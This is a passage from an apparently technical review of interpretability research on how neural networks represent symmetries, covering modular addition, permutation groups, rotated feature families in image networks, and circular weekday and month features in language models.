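Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different mixes of ordinary and constant attention. Among those with clean rings, the algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and the change came at a larger share in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may well be hybrids that use some rings for the clock algorithm and others for the pizza algorithm.

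Only a minority of the networks had clean rings. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if single-frequency waves made up at least 99.5% of its first four principal components. By this test, 34% of the one-layer transformers were circular, as were between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add. The low rates may partly reflect the criterion, since PCA can blend two rings of equal size into curves that look like neither. Still, the clock and the pizza describe the networks that passed this test rather than every network that learned to add.

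### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem. You can identify a number modulo 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is in the list 3, 10, 17 and so on, and in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, which for modular addition means a set of numbers with the same remainder after division by some factor of the modulus.

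A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful factors, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition of a coset. At frequency 14, neighbours on the ring are 8 apart, and a run of neighbours such as *c* − 16, *c* − 8, *c*, *c* + 8, *c* + 16 is an approximate coset. Each frequency sorts the numbers into different runs. On this account, the network finds the answer where the runs from several frequencies overlap.

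Their proofs assume neurons like those in Gromov's handmade solution, with cosine waves of a single frequency and phases that follow the same sum rule. They prove that such first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets. This nearly restates the assumption, because a cosine wave is positive along one arc of its ring and an arc is an approximate coset.

Their bound on the number of frequencies is more informative. If a network draws *m* frequencies at random and adds up the plain cosines, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other answer by more than δ*m*, provided that

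$$m > \frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where *n* is the modulus. Modulo 113, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. That is close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues had found. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. However, the formula uses the clock's scores, without the factor that weakens the pizza for distant pairs, so a pizza network may need more.

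The rest of the case is empirical. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers and many moduli, and the number of frequencies the networks used closely followed a logarithmic curve. The researchers could usually replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, though the deeper layers of transformers also required waves in *a* + *b*. Modulo 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide 66 and so produce exact cosets. The exception to the logarithmic curve was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used all of the roughly *n*/2 possible frequencies. Adding layers or a trainable embedding reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

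None of this contradicts the measurements of Zhong and colleagues. In the proposed algorithm, neurons pick out approximate cosets. The description deliberately leaves open how the weights do this, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza, but the distinction mostly doesn't affect how many frequencies to expect.

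*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a similar hypothesis in geometric terms. Each number in a pair corresponds to a point on a circle, so the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Their sums lie on a single circle. On this view, the clock and the pizza approximate the same map from the torus to the circle but differ in the shape of their intermediate activations.

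### How flawed neurons can add up to the right answer

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study how neurons that each give a distorted answer can together produce a correct one. Their network has no attention and adds the embeddings of the two numbers before they reach the neurons, much as constant attention does. They trained it on addition modulo 23, with 512 neurons. Each neuron learned one frequency, with an output phase equal to twice its input phase. This is the same phase rule as before, because both numbers share one input phase here. Among neurons of the same frequency, the input phases were spread evenly around the circle.

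For neurons that square their input, a neuron with frequency *w* and input phase φ adds the following to the score of *c*, up to a constant:

$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos w(a+b-c)+2\cos(wc+2\varphi)+\cos\big(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi\big)\Big]$$

As in Gromov's solution, the first term in the brackets builds up across neurons, while the other two depend on φ and cancel if the phases are spread evenly. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

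The factor in front of the brackets is the pizza algorithm's distance factor, squared because these neurons square their inputs, and it doesn't cancel. He and colleagues prove that when a network uses every frequency equally, the final scores are flat except for a peak at *a* + *b* and two peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the full peak is at 2 and the lower ones are at 3, which is 5 + 5, and at 1, which is 4 + 4. The correct answer always gets the highest score, and if the weights are large enough, the network assigns it nearly all of the probability.

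This proof concerns an idealised network with squaring neurons, perfectly balanced phases and all frequencies in equal measure. Trained ReLU networks have only been observed to come close to this. An experiment by He and colleagues helps connect the two. They replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4% with *x* or *x*³, which is chance level for 23 answers. ReLU is half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and balanced phases cancel the *x* part, so only the even part of the function matters.

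They also analyse how squaring neurons train from small random starting weights. The frequencies inside each neuron compete, and the one that starts out large and with phases already close to the doubling rule comes to dominate. This could be why the frequencies in a trained network vary so much from one random start to the next.

Majority voting is compatible with both earlier accounts and fills in a step of the pizza algorithm. The proof requires all the frequencies, not just a handful. This is consistent with the results of McCracken and colleagues, who also found all the frequencies in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, the setup He and colleagues use in their main experiments. The proof does not apply as it stands to a transformer that uses five frequencies.

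### Matrices and cosets of permutations

The disagreement was more fundamental for permutations, because two groups of researchers trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to opposite conclusions about whether it multiplies matrices. The six permutations of three objects illustrate the main ideas. If the objects, labelled 1, 2 and 3, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation moves the triangle onto itself and has a corresponding 2 × 2 matrix. These matrices form a group representation. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

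| Permutations | Movement of the triangle | Trace | Corners left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that changes nothing | None | 2 | 3 |
| The three swaps of two corners | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| The two that shift every corner | Rotation by 120 degrees | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the number of corners left in place.

Two permutations leave corner 3 where it is, the one that changes nothing and the swap of corners 1 and 2. They form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the group. Two other permutations send 3 to corner 1, and the last two send 3 to corner 2. These three pairs are cosets of the subgroup. Sorting the permutations by which corner they bring to position 3 gives three pairs of another kind. Mathematicians call the two kinds left and right cosets.

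*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices that represent them. The network turns permutations *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), where *ab* means doing *b* first and then *a*. It then scores each candidate *c* by the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹). If *c* is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle, so the score becomes 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

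Their main network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and learned the 120 permutations of five objects. Two group representations accounted for almost everything in its embeddings. The standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices and is the five-object version of the triangle, made up 93%. The sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, made up the other 7%. The traces of these two representations also explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.

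The fit was weaker inside the network, where 119 of the 128 neurons belonged to the standard representation but ρ(*ab*) explained only 11.3% of their variance. Most of the rest followed ρ(*a*) or ρ(*b*) alone. Deleting the ρ(*ab*) part still raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that the neurons multiply the matrices, but they did not work out how ReLU neurons would do so.

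Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and examined the values individual neurons receive before the ReLU. Nearly every neuron received only a few distinct values from each input, and those values were constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They measured this by dividing the sum of a neuron's variances within each coset by its total variance. Across 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, the ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons and below 10⁻⁶ for most. They had searched all the subgroups (156 for five objects) for the best match, but values this small would not arise by chance.

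On the triangle, we can build such a neuron to test whether *ab* sends corner 1 to corner 3. It does if *b* sends 1 to a corner that *a* then sends to 3. Give the three corners the values 1, 0 and −1. The neuron adds two inputs. *a* contributes the value of the corner it sends to 3, and *b* contributes minus the value of the corner to which it sends 1. The inputs cancel if the two corners are the same. Otherwise their sum is nonzero, and the neuron is active when it is positive. A partner neuron with all signs reversed is active when it is negative. When either neuron is active, *ab* does not send 1 to 3, so the output weights favour candidates that don't do so either. With neurons for every pair of corners, only one permutation is consistent with all the tests. Permutations of five objects require 25 such tests, and Stander and colleagues found that their networks do almost exactly this,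 along with similar tests for other subgroups.

### Why the same activations fit both accounts

We would also expect the values 1, 0 and −1 in this example from the matrix account. If we measure from the centre of the triangle, in the direction parallel to the side from corner 3 to corner 1, the corners lie at 1, 0 and −1 in suitable units. The value that the neuron receives from *a* is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the entries of ρ(*a*). It is also constant on cosets, since it depends only on which corner *a* brings to position 3. A researcher who analyses the neuron with the Fourier transform for permutations will therefore find a single group representation, while one who sorts its values by subgroup will find cosets, and both will be correct about the neuron.

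The scores can be read in the same two ways. The trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹) is one less than the number of corners that *ab* and *c* send to the same place. Each such corner corresponds to a coset that contains both permutations, so a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that match the traces even if it multiplies no matrices. The same relation holds for the standard representation of the permutations of five objects.

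| Finding | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow traces | Predicts it | Counting shared cosets gives the same pattern |
| Embeddings contain few group representations | Predicts it | Cosets of particular subgroups can produce it |
| Neurons are constant on cosets | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| A small but essential part of the activity follows ρ(*ab*) | Predicts it | Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation |
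| Loss falls when the absolute value replaces ReLU | Does not predict it | Predicts it |

The third row is the strongest evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues also found that neurons concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, while neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups had a correlation of about zero. The last row now looks like weaker evidence. In 2024 it described a strange property that proponents of the matrix account hadn't predicted. But He and colleagues found that modular addition networks also tolerate the absolute value, and traced this to balanced phases in waves that belong to group representations. This tolerance therefore doesn't seem to require exact cosets.

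Stander and colleagues also exchanged the embeddings for *a* and *b*, which reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%. Their account predicts all these results, but other accounts might too, because almost any mechanism that depends on two inputs cancelling would fail if one of them changed sign.

### Testing an explanation by proof

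Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both sides had missed. In their account, all the neurons that work together share the same arrow, and there is a neuron for every ordered pair of corners. For the standard representation of five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which makes 25 pairs. They also extracted a tetrahedron from a network trained on the permutations of four objects, and an icosahedron from one trained on the even permutations of five.

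The shared arrow combines separate coset tests into one symmetric calculation. When the contributions of all the pairs are summed, the score of *c* depends on the inputs only through *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when *c* = *ab*. The network is then equivariant in each input, so changing *a* or *b* by a permutation rearranges the scores in a fixed way. Trained networks are approximately equivariant, although their design does not require it.

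This account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained. Networks learned the standard representation much more often than a variant in which every matrix is multiplied by the permutation's sign, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest set of points that the variant's matrices permute has ten members instead of five, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all representations of the group of permutations of five objects, how often networks learn each one follows the size of this set rather than the size of the matrices.

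Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead exceeds this difference on an input, the real network must give the right answer. The share of such inputs is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is false, though it will then be poor.

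Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would give its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. A good explanation should make it possible to get nearly the same figure with less computation. If the idealised network is fully symmetric, one run is enough to check it. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and compared the methods.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
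|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| Explanation of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the 100 networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and 0% for most of the others. The matrix account produced no useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify what the ReLU neurons compute.

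The 0% guarantee for cosets does not refute the coset account, because a low guarantee may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or the proof is clumsy. The account specifies which inputs should cancel, but not the values the other cosets take or the exact output weights, so the program has to assume the worst about both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the account into a proof may have been harsher than necessary. A high guarantee is still strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters.

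They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as the originals. Since the interventions can produce such results even when the coset explanation is false, the original results are weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

Wu and colleagues found two problems in networks where their proofs failed. In some, the arrow varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at an inferior solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs and may replace the full sum with an approximation. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had neurons that combined a single group representation with constant values on cosets, so a survey of their features would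 have put them in one class, even though the explanation fits only about half of them.

McCracken and colleagues treat the coset findings as a refutation of the matrix account, and conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. "Refutation" is too strong, given that Wu and colleagues showed that the neurons have both properties, and that being constant on cosets does not by itself explain why each neuron uses only one group representation. The conjecture is untested for most groups. McCracken and colleagues trained only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations. They did not examine the groups in between, such as the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, on which Chughtai and colleagues had already trained networks in 2023.

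## Rotated and mirrored features in image networks

In modular arithmetic and permutation problems, the group is part of the task. An image classifier only has to name the object in a photograph. Rotations and reflections act on the photograph, but the task doesn't require the network to treat them systematically.

Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts the activations with it. Their design doesn't guarantee a similar symmetry for rotation, reflection, size or colour. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, still acquires rough versions of these symmetries by learning many transformed copies of the same feature.

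### Families of neurons

The best-studied family consists of ten neurons in layer mixed3b that respond to curved edges. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that each neuron responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and fires gradually less as the curve turns away from that orientation, whatever the curve's brightness, texture or colour. If we rotate an image around a point on a curve, the neuron that was firing there fires less and another fires more.

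Suppose the ten preferred orientations are 36 degrees apart and the ten activations are listed in order. Rotating the image by 36 degrees moves every activation one place along, with the last going to the front. A matrix that only reorders entries can do this, and applying it ten times restores the original order, so its powers are a group representation of the ten rotations. The family satisfies the equivariance equation to the extent that the spacing is even and the neurons are exact rotated copies of each other. Researchers can test this by rotating an image that activates one neuron and checking whether each of the others fires when the image reaches its preferred orientation.

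Olah and colleagues found other families throughout the network:

- Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers.
- Some colour detectors respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, and there are versions for different hues.
- In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs take their place, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left and right.

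They also include looser families, such as detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs. No simple operation on an image turns a long-snouted dog into a short-snouted one, so "group" is at best a metaphor for these families.

Symmetries can also interact. A colour contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as rotating the detector by 180 degrees, so a complete description of this family of detectors needs a group that combines hue and rotation.

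### Why only the relative angle matters

The weights that connect two families have a symmetry too. Take four curve detectors in an early layer and four in a later one, each set 90 degrees apart. Write *a*ᵢ for the activation of early detector *i*, and *W*ᵢ→ⱼ for the weight from early detector *i* to later detector *j*. A quarter turn of the image moves each early activation to the next detector. The later activations will move in step if detector *j* + 1 now receives what detector *j* received before:

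$$\sum_i W_{i+1\to j+1}\,a_i=\sum_i W_{i\to j}\,a_i$$

This holds for every pattern of early activations only if the weights match, so that *W*ᵢ₊₁→ⱼ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ→ⱼ. Each weight then depends only on the angle between the two detectors it connects.

| Early detector | Later, 0° | Later, 90° | Later, 180° | Later, 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* |
| 90° | *s* | *p* | *q* | *r* |
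| 180° | *r* | *s* | *p* | *q* |
| 270° | *q* | *r* | *s* | *p* |

Four values fill all sixteen cells. For two families of ten, ten values would replace a hundred. In a convolutional network, each value is a small grid of weights, because a later neuron takes input from a patch of the earlier layer. This grid must also rotate with the image. If the circuit is also symmetric under reflection, *q* and *s* are mirror images of each other, which leaves three grids to understand.

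Olah and colleagues found this pattern in InceptionV1. Each later curve detector is excited by early detectors with the same orientation (*p*) and inhibited by those with the opposite one (*r*), and the grids rotate as predicted. The description is even shorter when only one side of the circuit has an orientation. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors of every orientation, and one grid and its rotated copies describe all of these connections. The reverse happens with high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Their inputs have no preferred direction, and one rotating pattern builds the whole family. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied these detectors separately in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

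Olah and colleagues chose the curve example for its clean weights and even spacing, so it doesn't show how closely a typical circuit follows the rule. Four detectors exactly 90 degrees apart also cannot all belong to a family of ten spaced at 36 degrees, so at least one of these descriptions is rounded.

Two other results make it less likely that the researchers were reading patterns into the network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) read the curve-detection algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network. Olah and colleagues also trained a new network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. This design guaranteed families of neurons but not what they would detect, so the researchers could easily have found nothing similar to InceptionV1's features. The new network learned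 counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur. However, its accuracy was abysmal by their own account, and they matched the features by eye.

### Learning the feature and its symmetry together

Looking through neurons to find families of features is slow and misses features that a network spreads over several neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the network's early layers. Some of the SAE features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. The curve neurons therefore only approximate a strict ten-step rotation.

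An ordinary SAE learns each of these curve features separately, so researchers still have to notice that they are related. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built the relation into the training by adapting the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) had introduced to find features shared by several layers of a network. A group crosscoder looks for features across several transformed copies of an image instead of across layers.

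Gorton used the dihedral group of order 32, which consists of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 reflections. For each ImageNet image, the method records the activation in mixed3b at a chosen point, then transforms the image in all 32 ways and records the activation at the corresponding point each time. Joined end to end, the 32 activations form one long vector *x*. The encoder sees only *x*₀, the activation for the untransformed image, and computes a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*₀), never below zero, for each feature. The decoder has to predict all 32 activations from these strengths:

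$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x_0)\,d_i$$

Training minimises the average over the data of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises bad predictions, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each dictionary vector *d*ᵢ has 32 blocks, one for each transformation. If a feature detects a horizontal line, its first block is the activation pattern that line produces, and its fifth is the pattern for the line rotated by 90 degrees. A single learned vector therefore contains both the feature and its behaviour under the group.

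Comparing the blocks within one vector reveals the feature's own symmetry. Gorton did this for three features of decreasing curvature. The blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature matched after half a turn.

Simple geometry predicts this difference. The transformations that leave a shape unchanged form a subgroup, and the distinct versions of the shape correspond to its cosets, so the number of versions is 32 divided by the size of the subgroup. This gives the following counts for idealised shapes whose axes line up with the group's.

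| Shape | What leaves it unchanged | Distinct versions |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Doing nothing, half a turn, two reflections | 8 |
| Arc | Doing nothing, one reflection | 16 |
| S-curve | Doing nothing, half a turn | 16 |
| Dog's head in profile | Doing nothing | 32 |

The arc and the S-curve have the same number of rotated and mirrored versions. Rotation alone can produce every version of the arc, but no rotation turns an S-curve into its mirror image. This would explain why Olah and colleagues found S-curve detectors in mirrored pairs.

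If two features detect the same shape at different angles, their dictionary vectors contain the same blocks in a different order. To find families of related features, Gorton tried all 32 reorderings for every pair, used the best match as their similarity, and plotted similar features close together. The features formed clusters that largely agreed with the families researchers had already proposed, and one cluster ran through a range of corners and rounded bumps. The features of an ordinary SAE separated less clearly, but Gorton plotted them using a similarity measure that does not search over rotations, so rotated copies were less likely to lie together. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the measure rather than the crosscoder.

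The paper doesn't report how accurately the crosscoder predicts the activations, or any interventions on the features it found. It shows that the method can recover known symmetries in a well-studied layer, which is a sensible first test. We don't yet know whether the method finds correct families in a layer that nobody has studied.

### One curve or many detectors

Direct follow-up work on group crosscoders is scarce, but researchers have returned to the curve detectors. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows on a toy circle that an SAE can slightly lower its loss by "tiling" the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc. Some of the extra curve detectors found with SAEs could be such tiles, in which case the number of features in the family would depend on the SAE as well as on InceptionV1.

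Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single dictionary vectors with blocks of vectors that activate together. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As they rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split this loop into Fourier components, and those that repeat once, twice and three times per turn carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. They conclude that the curve neurons and the SAE features are both slices of one continuous manifold. Orientation suits such a claim better than weekdays do, because a curve can take any angle and researchers can show the network all the intermediate angles.

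Fel and colleagues checked that the higher waves were not noise. When they kept only the first wave and replaced the rest of the input with random noise of equal energy, the second and third waves fell to 0.04% each. But a family of ordinary tuned neurons would produce higher waves too. For example, if many detectors were evenly spaced and each response fell linearly from its peak to zero over 60 degrees on either side, their joint activations would trace a loop in which the first three waves carry about 55%, 31% and 11% of the variance. Narrower tuning would give more weight to the higher waves. The measured waves therefore don't distinguish a single manifold from a family of detectors, since both descriptions fit the same activations. Interventions on the block might show which of the two the later layers respond to, but Fel and colleagues didn't report any for the curves.

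They also suggest that the second wave explains curve neurons that repeat after 180 degrees. This seems to be a misreading, since Olah and colleagues say only that some rotated families repeat after 180 degrees, and Gorton's curve features needed a full turn to repeat.

### How well one matrix predicts a rotation

The same matrix should work for every image, so a loop traced by one synthetic curve is a weak test of symmetry. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether one matrix works across images in five networks. For each network, they learned a matrix that should turn the activation for an image into the activation for the same image after a quarter turn. Applying the matrix repeatedly should give the activations for larger turns. They measured the share of variance in the rotated activations that the matrix predicted, and compared it with the share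 predicted by assuming that the activation doesn't change. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the change that the matrix captures.

| Network and images | No change | Learned matrix | Share of change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
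| Galaxy classifier, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Blood-cell transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

Erdogan and Lucic take these results as support for the hypothesis that a linear map explains how activations change. The evidence is convincing for the two autoencoders, which learn to rebuild their input image. For the other three networks, the score is high mostly because the activations hardly move, and the matrix fails to capture between 38% and 63% of the movement.

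They use the matrix in an alternative to the group crosscoder. Their SAE learns one set of features that stays the same however the image is turned, and the matrix applies the rotation. A group crosscoder's dictionary grows in proportion to the size of the group, while this method needs one or two matrices for the groups they tested. On artificial data with known features, it recovered the features better than the alternatives in the harder cases, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. On galaxies and blood cells, its features also gave more accurate classifiers than those of the other SAEs. Their largest gains on the simple shapes are harder to interpret. Because the features don't encode rotation, the experimenter has to specify which rotation to restore, and this reveals part of the answer when the task is to identify a shape's orientation.

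### The choice of group and the training images

Every method here requires the researcher to choose the group in advance. A wrong choice can hide a feature, as the additive Fourier transform did for modular multiplication, and an incomplete choice can hide part of one. For example, a crosscoder for rotations and reflections would show that a colour contrast detector repeats after a full turn, but it could not show that half a turn is equivalent to swapping the hues. Erdogan and Lucic tested groups of up to 32 operations on artificial data, but only quarter turns, with and without flips, on the activations of real networks. They leave larger and continuous groups to future work.

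The symmetry also varies with depth. *SEIS* (2026) scored each layer of ResNet-18, another convolutional network, on equivariance, meaning how predictably its activations changed when the image was rotated or similarly distorted. This score was about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth, while a separate score for invariance, meaning no change at all, rose from 0.11 to 0.34. This agrees with Olah and colleagues' observation that rotated families occur mainly in early vision, and mixed3b may be a good place to look for them.

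Some of the symmetry may come from the training data. Researchers often add flipped or rotated copies to the training images, which rewards a network for handling both versions. The two autoencoders for which a single matrix worked almost perfectly were trained on randomly rotated or flipped images. The vision transformer was trained on ordinary photographs, but it also differed in design and task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rotating or flipping the images.

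Photographs also have symmetries. A small patch of an edge can appear at almost any angle, while a dog faces left about as often as right but is rarely upside down. These symmetries alone could produce rotated families in early layers and mirrored pairs in later ones, but so could training with flipped images. To separate the two explanations, someone could train the same network with and without flipped images and count the mirrored pairs. Neither Olah and colleagues nor Gorton reports such an experiment.

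## Days and months in language models: how the circles were found

Engels and colleagues found the rings of weekdays without specifying a symmetry group, or even a concept, in advance. With images, a researcher can rotate the input and see how the activations change. The nearest equivalent for text is to swap "Monday" for "Tuesday", but a researcher would try that only after deciding that days were worth studying. Engels and colleagues wanted an automatic search for rings and other multi-dimensional features, so they first had to define what counts as a multi-dimensional feature.

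### When a feature needs two dimensions

Anyone can plot two unrelated one-dimensional features against each other and get a picture in a plane. To rule out such cases, Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift turns its coordinates into two numbers, *a* and *b*, that meet either of two conditions:

- The feature is separable if *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
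- The feature is a mixture if some share of its points falls exactly on the line *b* = 0 and the rest lie elsewhere. Their example is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is irreducible. The definition extends to more dimensions in the same way. A ring is not always irreducible. Suppose a network placed four equally common seasons at the corners of a square. The square can be rotated so that its corners are at (±1, ±1). Two independent yes-or-no features would produce the same four points, so the ring of seasons is separable.

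Real activations are noisy and rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two indices:

$$S(\mathbf f)=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b)$$

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf f)=\max_{\mathbf v,\,c}\;P\Big(|\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

The separability index *S* is the smallest mutual information *I* between the two coordinates over all rotations, where *I* measures how much can be learned about one coordinate from the other. If *S* is high, no rotation makes the two coordinates independent. The mixture index *M* is the largest share of the points that a narrow stripe across the plane can cover. The parameter ε, which was 0.1 in the main tests, sets the stripe's width. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high *S* and a low *M*. On artificial data, the best stripe covered 64% of the points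 in an obvious mixture and 18% of those in an irreducible feature.

Seven weekdays at the exact corners of a heptagon are a mixture by the strict definition, for the same reason that dog breeds are. A line through any two corners contains those two points but not the other five. No line contains an appreciable share of a continuous ring, so whether the weekdays strictly count as irreducible depends partly on whether any activations fall between them. By the mixture index, the difference is one of degree, since the best stripe covers 29% of the seven points (if the days are equally common) and about 22% of a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that activations between the weekdays would lower the index, though they don't require them.

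Both indices describe only how the points are spread out. Engels and colleagues also drafted a definition based on interventions. Under it, a subspace qualifies only if copying its contents from one prompt to another always changes the model's output to match. They set this definition aside because it needs a chosen set of prompts, which an open-ended search doesn't have.

### Searching through a dictionary

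The search relies on how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents points on a ring. Its training penalises using many dictionary vectors at once. Two vectors are enough to span the ring's plane, but the SAE would need both for almost every point. With a larger dictionary, it can spread vectors around the ring and represent each point using only a few nearby ones. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues, an SAE with ten vectors did this.

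Neighbouring vectors on the ring point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. With seven evenly spaced vectors, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, while the most distant pairs have −0.90. A method that links every pair with a similarity above 0.5 will still put all seven vectors in one group, because the links between neighbours form a closed chain.

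The search has three steps:

1. Cluster the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the model's activations from the vectors in that cluster alone, and skip any activation that uses none of them.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations, and look for irreducible shapes in the planes of successive components, either by eye or with the two indices.

Engels and colleagues first applied this to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked at plots of about half. Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a ring. They then trained SAEs with 65,536 vectors each on Mistral 7B, a larger open model. At layer 8 they got about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000. The days and months appeared again,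 but nothing else was clearly both interesting and irreducible. The results were not very sensitive to the similarity threshold, and the cluster of days appeared over a middle range of thresholds. Lower thresholds merged everything and higher ones split everything apart.

The rings were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, and the ring grew wider along it, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

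This is good evidence for the claim about arrangement, because neither the clustering nor PCA uses the order of the days. Ignoring starting point and direction, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a ring and almost 20 million for twelve months. Someone looking through hundreds of clusters could conceivably find the days in the right order by luck, but not the months. The ring of years, however, does not correspond to a cyclic group, because 1900 does not follow 1999.

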